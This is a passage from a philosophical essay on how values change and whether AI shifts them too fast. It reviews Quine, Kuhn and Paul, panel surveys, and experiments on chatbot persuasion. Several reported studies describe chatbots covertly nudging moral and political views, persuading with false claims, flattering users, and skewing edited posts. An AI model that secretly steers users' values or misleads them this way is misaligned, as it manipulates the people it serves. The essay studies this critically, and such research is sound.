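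Forty years later Quine regretted this "needlessly strong statement of holism" and spoke instead of clusters of sentences "just inclusive enough to have critical semantic mass", meaning large enough to imply something that people can observe. Verhaegh argues that this was only a change of emphasis, though many readers took it as a change of mind. Quine still thought that every test puts the whole of science at stake, but only in what he called a legalistic sense, because a determined scientist could always save a failing theory by altering logic or the meanings of words. He had come to find that point uninteresting. He never withdrew the claim that people can revise any statement, even a logical law. He thought such laws were only very obvious, and that obviousness "resists change but does not preclude it."

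Values also imply nothing on their own. "Keep your promises" doesn't settle what to do on a particular afternoon until someone adds what they promised, to whom, and which promises count. A cluster of values reaches critical mass when it implies verdicts about cases, which people can then recognise as acceptable or not. Such a cluster can be much smaller than a whole outlook, so someone could replace an entire cluster and still test the new one, provided that their judgments of those cases don't come only from it.

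Verhaegh describes a dispute about mathematics that shows what the outside test might look like. The philosopher Penelope Maddy proposed that mathematicians should judge new axioms by mathematical standards alone. Her critics replied that mathematicians earn this independence because their work is so useful to everyone else, which gives everyone else a legitimate interest in their standards. Similarly, if a hospital replaced its whole code about what to tell patients, the doctors might find the new code perfectly coherent, but patients, their families and the courts would still have their old values and would have to live with the code. Their complaints can reveal faults that a check for coherence would miss.

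On this reading, the condition allows wholesale change within a cluster if something outside the cluster that bears on it has stayed fixed. This is a weaker requirement than keeping most commitments in place, and I think it is more defensible. The well-known examples of sweeping change are a good way to test it.

### Scientific revolutions

Participants in Bramley's experiments occasionally changed their whole model at once, which a short search doesn't easily explain. Bramley and colleagues suggest adding a threshold to the algorithm, so that a learner whose predictions get bad enough starts over. They compare this to historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's "paradigm shift".

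Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions. When enough problems resist solution, a new paradigm may replace it. He thought this change must occur "all at once (though not necessarily in an instant) or not at all." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* also reads the book as saying that a respectable theory of rational procedure must fit most of what scientists actually do. If so, a norm that condemned Copernicus and Einstein would be at fault.

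Mercury's orbit is a fair test of whether revision must be piecemeal. Newton's theory left a small part of the orbit's rotation unexplained, about 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein's general relativity, which accounted for it in 1915, changed the accepted ideas of space, time, mass and gravity together. Verhaegh lists what astronomers had relied on in testing Newton's theory, including their telescopes, their observational skill, and their ways of measuring angles, distances and time. Almost all of that survived the change, along with decades of records of Mercury's position. Supporters of Newton and Einstein could agree on the 43 seconds even while disagreeing about what gravity was.

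Kuhn himself later listed five things that scientists value on both sides of a revolution: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He added that they can reasonably weigh these differently, so the list doesn't determine their choice. The philosopher Larry Laudan went further in *Science and Values* (1984), arguing that theories, methods and aims seldom change at the same time, and that revolutions look sudden because historians compare the beginning with the end.

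So scientific revolutions are compatible with the weaker condition, and mostly support it. They offer less reassurance about ethics, because judgments about cases depend on a person's other values, and a moral revolution would therefore probably leave less that both sides could agree on.

### Traditions in crisis

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought Kuhn made crises look more total than they are. His paper "Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science" (1977) begins with crises in ordinary life. In one example, a man who believes his employer and colleagues value him is suddenly sacked. He can't resolve this by correcting one belief, because he no longer knows how to interpret any of their past behaviour, such as whether a smile in the corridor meant friendship, pity or nothing.

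MacIntyre answered that the man needs a new account of events that also explains how he came to believe the old one. A sweeping change can fail this test. "They always hated me" is coherent, but it doesn't explain his two promotions. To pass, he has to remember what he used to believe and why, so his memory has to stay fairly intact even if his opinion of everybody changes.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre applied the idea to whole moral and intellectual traditions. He held that a tradition gets out of a crisis when its members find new ideas that solve the old problems, explain why the tradition could not solve them before, and keep some continuity with its earlier beliefs. Sometimes they find the solution in a rival tradition instead, and have to admit by their own standards that the rival is superior. They then keep little more than their sense of which problems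 mattered and their recognition that they had failed to solve them. I find this convincing for people who have learned both traditions well, which MacIntyre compared to learning a second first language, but few people spend the years that takes.

He rejected the idea of doubting everything, pointing out that Descartes claimed to have set aside all his beliefs but kept writing in French and Latin.

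### The Crow after the buffalo

Science and MacIntyre's traditions changed because people found problems in their own ideas. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear describes a people whose values could no longer be applied because outsiders had destroyed their way of life. The Crow of the northern Great Plains lived by hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. A warrior showed courage by striking an enemy with a special stick, or by planting the stick in the ground and refusing to retreat past it. In the 1880s the buffalo disappeared, the Crow moved onto a reservation, and the United States government ended war between tribes.

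Lear argues that the Crow lost more than the opportunity to be brave. Once there were no battles, planting a stick in the ground no longer counted as anything. Raising sons, preparing a meal and much else had taken their meaning from hunting and war, and lost it at about the same time. The Crow's last great chief, Plenty Coups, told his biographer that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened".

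No norm of gradual revision could have helped, since the Crow didn't choose the pace. But even here, not everything changed. When Plenty Coups was about nine, he dreamed that the buffalo vanished and a storm flattened every tree in the forest except the one where the chickadee lived. The elders took this to mean that the Crow's way of life would end and that they should imitate the chickadee, which listens and learns from others' mistakes. As chief, Plenty Coups drew on their interpretation to justify negotiating with the government, defending Crow land and urging the young to get an education. He came to treat all three as what courage now required.

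The Crow admired the chickadee's virtues and took dreams seriously as a source of guidance long before the reservation existed, so neither came from the people who were taking away the rest. This gave them a limited but independent basis for judging new ways of living. Lear argues that it was reasonable for Plenty Coups to hope for a good life he could not yet describe, but such hope is different from being able to tell whether a proposed life was good. The Crow needed decades to begin doing that. Lear's example shows that people can survive the loss of most of their central values at once, but it gives no reason to think that they can judge well while it is happening.

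### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. In her invented example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. Their friends, who have all done it, say that it is wonderful and that nobody can understand it beforehand. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

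Paul argues that a person can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would value most. They can't imagine the outcome well enough, and the experience may replace the preferences they would use to value it. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life, with its new preferences, would be like.

Becoming a parent is in one respect compatible with the piecemeal condition, since new parents keep most of their commitments and their memories of life without a child. But the few commitments that change may be the ones they would use to judge the change, and counting how many values stayed the same would not reveal this. A vampire's approval of being a vampire is weak evidence that the change was good, as is agreement among newly acquired values, and for the same reason.

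Parents' judgments of how they have changed are more trustworthy than those of Paul's vampires, because many parents complain. They love the child but miss their sleep, their work or their friends, and a few say they would not do it again. Those complaints come from values that parenthood has not changed, so parents are not judging parenthood only by the values it gave them. Paul's vampires are all enthusiastic, and that unanimity ought to worry anyone thinking of becoming one.

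Agnes Callard offers another reply in *Aspiration* (2018), which is that people usually grow into new values instead of leaping to them. Someone who wants to love classical music goes to concerts before they enjoy them, guided by a partial sense of what other listeners hear. Over several years they may come to care about something that once bored them, and at any point they can ask whether it is worth the evenings they spend on it. This account fits music well but parenthood less well, because a child arrives on a particular day and the parents have to do most of their learning afterwards.

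## How fast do people's values change, with and without AI?

Adults revise their lasting commitments less often than the examples of Paul's new parents or Callard's music lover might suggest. The best evidence comes from panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions several times. Ordinary polls sample different people each time, so they can show that a country's views have changed but not whether any individual's have.

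### The ordinary pace

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined whether changes in people's survey answers last. It used 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. People often gave a different answer from one interview to the next. If someone has changed their mind, their second answer should predict their third better than the first answer does. If they have a settled view and their answers just vary from day to day, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Most questions fitted the settled pattern better. Lasting change showed up mainly in public behaviour and on a few prominent issues, including gay rights.

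Four years is a short time in which to see values change. Philipp Lersch's *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023) used longer panels from five countries and found more lasting change, though usually little in any one person.

If most adults' values stay roughly the same, societies must change largely through young people replacing old ones, which limits how fast they can change. In the United States, deaths and eighteenth birthdays replace roughly 1.5% of the adult population each year. Suppose 80% of new adults hold a view that only 30% of those who died held. Replacement then raises support by 1.5% of the 50-point gap, or 0.75 points a year. The share of total change that comes from replacement varies by subject. In a study of 10,830 works of fiction published between 1880 and 1999, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) traced about 55% of the change over time to when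 authors were born, as opposed to when they published.

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has since covered most of the world's population, gives a sense of how fast values usually change. The share of British respondents who called homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 66% in 2022, and the share who said the same of divorce rose from 18% to 64%. Both rose by a little over one percentage point a year. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who led the survey for decades, thought such trends came mostly from younger generations replacing older ones, because people who grow up in security keep different priorities for life. He and two colleagues later argued that norms about sex and gender can change faster once the new view approaches a majority, since the pressure to conform then starts to work in its favour. However, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Dan Medvedev (2024)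 compared 76 countries in the same survey and found that their values had drifted further apart, especially on tolerance.

### A fast case

Few attitudes have changed as quickly as Americans' views on same-sex marriage. The polling company Gallup asks every May whether the law should recognise such marriages:

| 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
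| 40% | 44% | 53% | 50% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 61% | 64% | 67% |

Support rose by 27 points in nine years, or three points a year. That is about four times what replacement could plausibly produce, so many adults must have changed their minds. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 28% of supporters said they had once held a different view, and the most common reason they gave was knowing someone who was gay. They had a source outside the argument, a friend or cousin they already cared about, and most had years to think it over.

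Even at this pace, a person would have few unsettled values at once. Suppose all forty of a person's values changed as fast as American opinion on same-sex marriage did. About three people in a hundred would change any given value in a year, so the average person would change 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 values a year. If each change took a year to settle, about one of the forty values would be unsettled at any time. The true number is higher because polls miss switches that cancel each other out, but Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that many of those switches are temporary. So in ordinary life, the piecemeal condition is easy to meet for a person's values as a whole. It may be harder to meet within a small group of closely linked values, for example when someone leaves a strict religion.

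### A chatbot and eight small offences

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern policies or candidates. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change moral judgments. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral eight minor offences were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful.

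After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same offence again. For four of the offences, one chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to shift the rating without saying so. If the first rating was above five, it brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the offender was under. If the rating was below five, it emphasised neglected duties and foreseeable harm. For the other four offences, a different chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight offences again.

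| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Not pushed | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions. Among all 47 people, the ratings it pushed towards leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

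The weakness of the design is that the chatbot pushed nearly every rating towards the middle of the scale, where ratings tend to go anyway. Someone who gives an offence an 8 may have been in a severe mood that day and is likely to give it a 7 next time, an effect called regression to the mean. This effect doesn't show up in the bottom row because high ratings that would drift down cancel out low ratings that would drift up. Teng and colleagues had also picked offences that an earlier group rated close to the midpoint on average, so a 7.5 was already unusual.

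Teng and colleagues addressed this problem in a supplement by splitting the unpushed ratings into those that began above five and those that began below. Neither set moved reliably over the five-minute conversation, while the pushed ratings did, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate shift. But over the next two weeks, the unpushed high ratings also fell, while the pushed ones held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it fits equally well with the chatbot having hastened a fall that would have happened anyway. The gap between pushed and unpushed ratings narrowed during those two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the effect grew stronger.

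A rough calculation suggests that regression to the mean could explain the shift towards leniency better than the shift towards strictness. The ratings pushed towards leniency started 2.09 points above the unpushed average of 5.40 and ended 1.57 above it. Regression alone would produce that fall if ratings kept three-quarters of their distance from the average over two weeks, which would not be surprising for a single question. But the same rate would raise the low ratings, which were pushed towards strictness, only from 3.19 to about 3.74, well below the 4.67 that Teng and colleagues observed. This is some evidence that five minutes with a chatbot can make people stricter for two weeks, though it comes from only 26 people, and the supplement's check on the low ratings after two weeks was inconclusive.

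The comparison also can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of discussion. The control group talked about pets, so we don't know what would have happened if they had discussed the offence with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them. Thinking about a bad manager's motives for five minutes might by itself moderate people's views.

Participants also rated how much punishment each offender deserved, but these ratings didn't consistently change in line with their judgments of immorality. People whom the chatbot had made stricter wanted more punishment two weeks later, but the effect wasn't clear immediately after the conversation. People it had made more lenient didn't reliably want less. Teng and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and punishment is a separate kind of judgment. Participants may also have changed one judgment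 without yet working out what it implied for related ones, which is what an open change would look like. With so few participants, the inconsistency could also be noise.

Other researchers have studied plain moral advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that a recommendation influenced people's judgments about a dilemma whether or not it came with an argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found instead that advice with reasons swayed people about as much as pressure from other humans, and that unexplained advice swayed them less. The disagreement matters because people can compare an argument with their other commitments, but a recommendation without reasons gives them little to compare.

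### Political persuasion

The political experiments are far larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The paper's reported sample of 76,977 counts responses. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, puts the number of people at more than 42,000 and the average shift at about ten points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model.

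Opinions about well-known politicians moved much less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked more than 2,300 Americans to chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift at two or three points out of 100, which is more than political advertising usually achieves. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". In Canada and Poland, a chatbot arguing for a candidate raised the chance that people would choose that candidate by six to ten points compared with one arguing for the opponent. The shifts reached double figures on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most voters had presumably thought less about.

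Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with a campaign advertisement in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested seven models on 19,145 people. A chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. The researchers measured both effects immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show which lasted longer.

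In all these experiments, the model had instructions to persuade people. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) also tested a version without those instructions in *The AI's Poker Face*. They recruited 616 people in Britain, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some talked to a version told to keep an assigned stance if it could defend it, and others to a version with no assigned stance. People moved towards the assigned stance, and moved further when it was pro-feminist. The version with no assigned stance also moved people towards feminism, which Frantzi and colleagues attribute to leanings the model picked up in training. The control group only recorded a short statement of their views, so part of the effect might come from conversation itself, but that wouldn't explain why people moved in one direction. Nearly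 every conversation contained flattery, which affected how people felt about the conversation but didn't predict who changed their mind.

AI's persuasive power seems to come largely from how much it can say. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat every class of human persuader, including world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters typed about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. This is some evidence that pace matters, but the restriction made the AI's messages shorter as well as slower, so we can't tell which change removed the advantage.

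The same experiments suggest that people check very little during such a conversation. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more minds it changed, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. Comparing what someone says with what you already believe should catch at least some errors, but it seems to have caught few in these 14-minute conversations.

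### How much of the effect lasts

Most of these shifts fade, though seldom completely. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained in the American election study.

The longest follow-up of a large experiment comes from the 2026 contest between AI and human experts. That September, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, AI had raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

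*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) measured whether persuasion by an AI lasted 18 weeks. GPT-3.5, an older model, produced arguments for letting people buy and sell kidneys, and participants rated the idea on a nine-point scale. Among those who returned after 18 weeks, the average rating had risen from 3.95 to 4.27, a statistically reliable change, while the control group's rating hadn't moved. The right test of whether the persuasion lasted compares the two groups' changes, and these no longer differed statistically at seven weeks or at 18. In a second experiment, attitudes had changed more among people who remembered the conversation vividly, but not among those who remembered the argument accurately.

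| Study | What AI tried to change | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral ratings, towards strictness | +1.25 of 9 points | +1.48 after two weeks |
| Lin and colleagues | Choice between Harris and Trump | 2–3 of 100 points | About a third left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinions on British policies | About 10 of 100 points | 36–42% left after a month |
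| Sheen | Opinions on selling kidneys | About +0.6 of 9 points | No reliable difference from controls after 7 or 18 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Opinions on British policies | 12.9 of 100 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

Most of the shift seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part stays. If the effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, about one ten-thousandth of it would be left after ten months, but the 2026 study found that 14% remained. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and people. The most important unknown is probably whether these small remaining shifts add up when someone has many such conversations.

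These experiments also don't show why the effects fade. Some people may have compared the new opinion with the rest of what they think and rejected it, which is how the piecemeal test should work. Others may have forgotten the conversation and gone back to their old answer.

Fading is also less reassuring if several values shift together, because even a shift that lasts only six weeks can support other new values during that time. None of these experiments tested whether a whole group of related values would reinforce one another if they were all shifted at once.

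### Opinions and values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions on particular issues. Someone can turn against a higher minimum wage because a chatbot told them about job losses in Seattle, and still care about poor people as much as before. Even the ratings in Hong Kong were of single cases, and a person who lowers their rating of the manager's offence from 8 to 7 hasn't necessarily stopped valuing fairness.

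Some evidence suggests that AI changes opinions mainly by changing beliefs about facts. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had models try different persuasion strategies, and supplying plenty of information worked best. Two strategies aimed more directly at values did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral outlook, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal experience. But Chen and colleagues found that the information strategy made GPT-4.1 markedly less persuasive and most of the other models slightly more persuasive.

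If AI mostly changes factual beliefs, values are safer than they appear from the headline numbers, but still at some risk. Daniels relied on background theories to test values. Someone who gets those theories from a chatbot may keep all their values for now but be less able to test the next change in them.

The question about feminism comes closest to asking about a value, since it is partly about how much equality matters and how much of it is enough. But Frantzi and colleagues asked it only once before the conversation and once after, so they didn't measure whether any change lasted. None of the persuasion experiments asked people to rank the things they care about most, and then to rank them again a year later.

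### From the laboratory to daily life

Simon thinks persuading people is harder in a real campaign than in an experiment. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign must first get people's attention, and changing a view someone already holds is even harder. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether the cause is good or bad. He accepts that AI makes persuasion cheap, citing an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people.

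Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out. That might have made them more guarded than they would be in daily life, in which case the experiments understate the risk.

The best test of Simon's argument came out in November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for whatever they liked, such as planning trips and checking facts. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This went on for eight weeks. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same period and then had a single,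 openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034. In a simulated referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would shift the vote by 21 percentage points and one percentage point, respectively. At the pace American opinion changed on same-sex marriage, a 21-point shift would take seven years. One point in eight weeks would also be fast if the effect kept accumulating, but Velez and colleagues surveyed people every week and saw no sign that it did. Their chatbot, like Teng's, usually pushed people back towards the middle. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because the researchers compared everyone with people who had started from similar views and used a normal chatbot.

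Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never heard about it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically gave it about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, and their views moved no further.

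The effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, among people who had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the day before the final survey, and smaller when the window was a week. This fits with the effect fading quickly, although people who talk about money on a given day may differ from those who don't. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues told participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later, so hidden persuasion can work when someone else chooses the subject.

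Users of the stealth version were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as other users did and used it about as often. A company whose chatbot was designed to persuade more forcefully would risk losing customers.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to values. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and values should be harder to change. They also gave the chatbot only a single instruction and did not train it to persuade, which a determined company could do. More importantly, the argument that relevant conversations are rare applies better to politics than to private life. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude chatbot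 in one week of September 2026. A chatbot instructed to influence people's views on a referendum has to wait until the subject comes up. But someone who asks whether to forgive their brother has already raised a question of values, and a model with leanings of its own, like the one in the feminism study, can influence their answer without a secret instruction.

### Studies that last months

Around a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults say they use AI every day, according to surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026). A few researchers have begun to follow users for weeks or months, but they have mostly measured things other than values.

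*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closest in design. Its participants discussed a single topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same chatbot for four weeks. Other researchers can use the resulting collection of more than 30,000 conversational turns to study how persuasion and trust develop from session to session. In *Tailored to you*, participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, thought it more competent and told it more about themselves. These aren't changes in values, but people tend to take advice from someone they feel close to and think competent.

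*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers the longest period, about a year. It studied users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities. Its main finding is that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with other humans. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants came back, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

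*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a similar shift away from people. In two experiments, participants who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The researchers then set up a month of daily use with OpenAI to see whether that preference lasts outside the laboratory. A lasting preference could weaken the test of coherence even if no chatbot changed anyone's values directly. Friends and relatives are often the first to notice that someone's new idea of loyalty doesn't fit how that person has always behaved, and they can only notice if the person talks to them.

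## Does AI shift many values at once, or hold them in place?

Nobody has followed people's values through years of ordinary AI use, so researchers have reasoned from models, simulations and indirect data. They have arrived at two opposite worries. On the simultaneous-change hypothesis, AI changes so many connected values at once that people have too few unchanged values left to judge the changes by. On the anchoring hypothesis, AI keeps repeating people's existing values back to them, so their values change too slowly or stop changing. Only simultaneous change would break the piecemeal condition, but anchoring might leave people with values that no longer suit their lives.

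### One adviser for everything

A few AI systems now advise a large part of the world. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites company figures of more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini. Someone might once have asked a priest about marriage, a union official about work and a doctor about drinking. Those advisers disagreed with one another and changed their minds at different times. A chatbot can answer all three questions, and when its developer releases a new version, the answers can change for all its users in the same week.

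A shared adviser could also leave no outsiders to help test a change. Patients and courts would be less likely to find faults in the hospital's new code if they consulted the model that helped write it, because their values might shift along with the doctors'.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the broadest argument that AI could change culture too fast. They treat beliefs, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. In the past, they argue, a variant usually had to benefit people or appeal to them, and communities with very harmful cultures tended to lose out to others. Societies also developed cultural "antibodies", such as wariness of spam email and online radicalisation, but only through slow and painful experience. With AI, people and companies could create and test new variants much faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to make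 manipulation more effective and ideologies more extreme, and to erode customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests. They consider the speed dangerous in itself, even if human tastes still decide which ideas succeed.

This applies the formula for open changes to a whole society. The adjustment time is how long the society needs to develop antibodies, and AI raises the rate of change. But Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate either quantity, and AI might also shorten the adjustment time. Someone who sees an alarming video can ask a chatbot within seconds whether it is genuine, or what critics say about the movement behind it. Producing ideas quickly also doesn't necessarily change people quickly, as the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion showed.

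### Does one change spread to others?

AI could shift many values by pushing on each of them, or by changing one in a way that spreads to the rest. Political scientists have studied this kind of spread among opinions. In 1964 Philip Converse used the term "dynamic constraint" for the degree to which a change in one opinion changes related ones. He distinguished it from static constraint, which is how well one opinion predicts another at a single moment.

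*Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2020) reports experiments that gave people information bearing directly on one issue but not on a related one, then asked about both. The information changed opinions on the first issue but hardly changed opinions on the related one. This held for political elites as well as ordinary citizens, and even for people whose opinions were already highly consistent. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)*, which corrects the published article, confirms that the pooled effect on related opinions was too small to distinguish from zero.

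Other experiments have had similar results. According to Coppock and Green, researchers have changed people's beliefs about how unequal incomes are without much changing their views on whether the economic system is unfair. In one exception, canvassers talked to voters at their doors about transgender rights, and the voters' views on gay rights changed as well.

If a change in one opinion needs time to spread to others, a month doesn't seem to be enough. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that opinion pieces moved readers about half a point on a seven-point scale and that the shift lasted at least a month. Effects on other issues were very small and statistically insignificant. People may also fail to see that two issues are connected. In *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, 2,414 Americans read facts about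 income inequality and social mobility, and some also read that the two were linked. The facts strongly changed the beliefs they targeted but not more peripheral ones.

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks*, did find that change spreads from one attitude to others. In two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, they first mapped which attitudes went together, then changed people's attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, and those closer to the target on the map typically changed more. In an interview with Grossmann, *How we connect our political beliefs*, Brandt offers a possible reason for the conflicting results. Opinions that go together across a society need not be connected in any one person's mind. Americans who support abortion rights tend to oppose the death penalty, but someone could change their mind about one without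 thinking about the other.

So a change in one opinion probably affects closely related opinions but has little effect on others. AI is therefore unlikely to transform a person's whole outlook by changing one part of it. To shift many values at once, it would have to influence many of them directly.

But if a change in one belief spreads only weakly to others, coherence is a weaker test of new values. When someone changes one belief but not another that seems related, the two may never have been connected, or the person may not have noticed that they now conflict. An unnoticed conflict doesn't prevent the change, so an influence that pushed separately on ten issues might meet little resistance from the links between them. People do seem to resolve conflicts within a close group of beliefs. In *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs*, which studied beliefs about genetically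 modified food and childhood vaccines, people whose beliefs fitted together badly were more likely to change them when researchers intervened, and their beliefs fitted together better afterwards.

Coppock and Green suspect that consistency comes partly from other people. In another of their experiments, participants gave more consistent answers when someone chided them for contradicting themselves. Politicians may be chided this way more often than voters. An assistant that remembers past conversations could also help people notice contradictions they had missed, but it would gain some influence over which belief they gave up.

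### Do the systems push in one direction?

The test of coherence is weakest against new values that already fit together, so it matters whether AI pushes people's values in a consistent direction across subjects.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models from five families draft or polish social media posts on 13 contested subjects. They told the models to keep the writer's meaning, then used software to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Every model shifted the opinions in the posts, and models from different companies mostly shifted them in similar directions. The researchers think the similarity may be because the models learned from much the same text.

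It is less clear that these shifts form a consistent outlook. When Google's Gemma 3 polished posts from Twitter, it made them more favourable to every subject except atheism. Posts about Hillary Clinton and posts about Donald Trump both became more favourable. This looks partly like a habit of upbeat wording. Ideology may also play a part, since the opinions models gave when asked directly correlated moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. On atheism, though, the models gave favourable opinions but still tended to edit posts against it. Asking a model what it thinks is therefore a poor way to predict how it will influence people.

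Small edits can have larger effects once people react to one another. In the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, each person's opinion is a weighted average of the one they started with and the ones their friends seem to hold after AI has edited their posts. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their starting opinion a weight of 20%, and AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 1, so that a single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. Readers adjust to the edited posts, then write new posts, which AI edits again. Average opinion settles at about 0.64, nearly three times as far from the start as one edit would take it.

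This example assumes that AI edits every post and that people care a great deal about what their friends think. In simulations on real social networks, Tsirtsis and colleagues drop the first assumption and still find amplification. They also tested Grok, the chatbot built into X, which adds context to posts when users ask. Grok supported a post's position more often when the post was against abortion than when it was for abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions.

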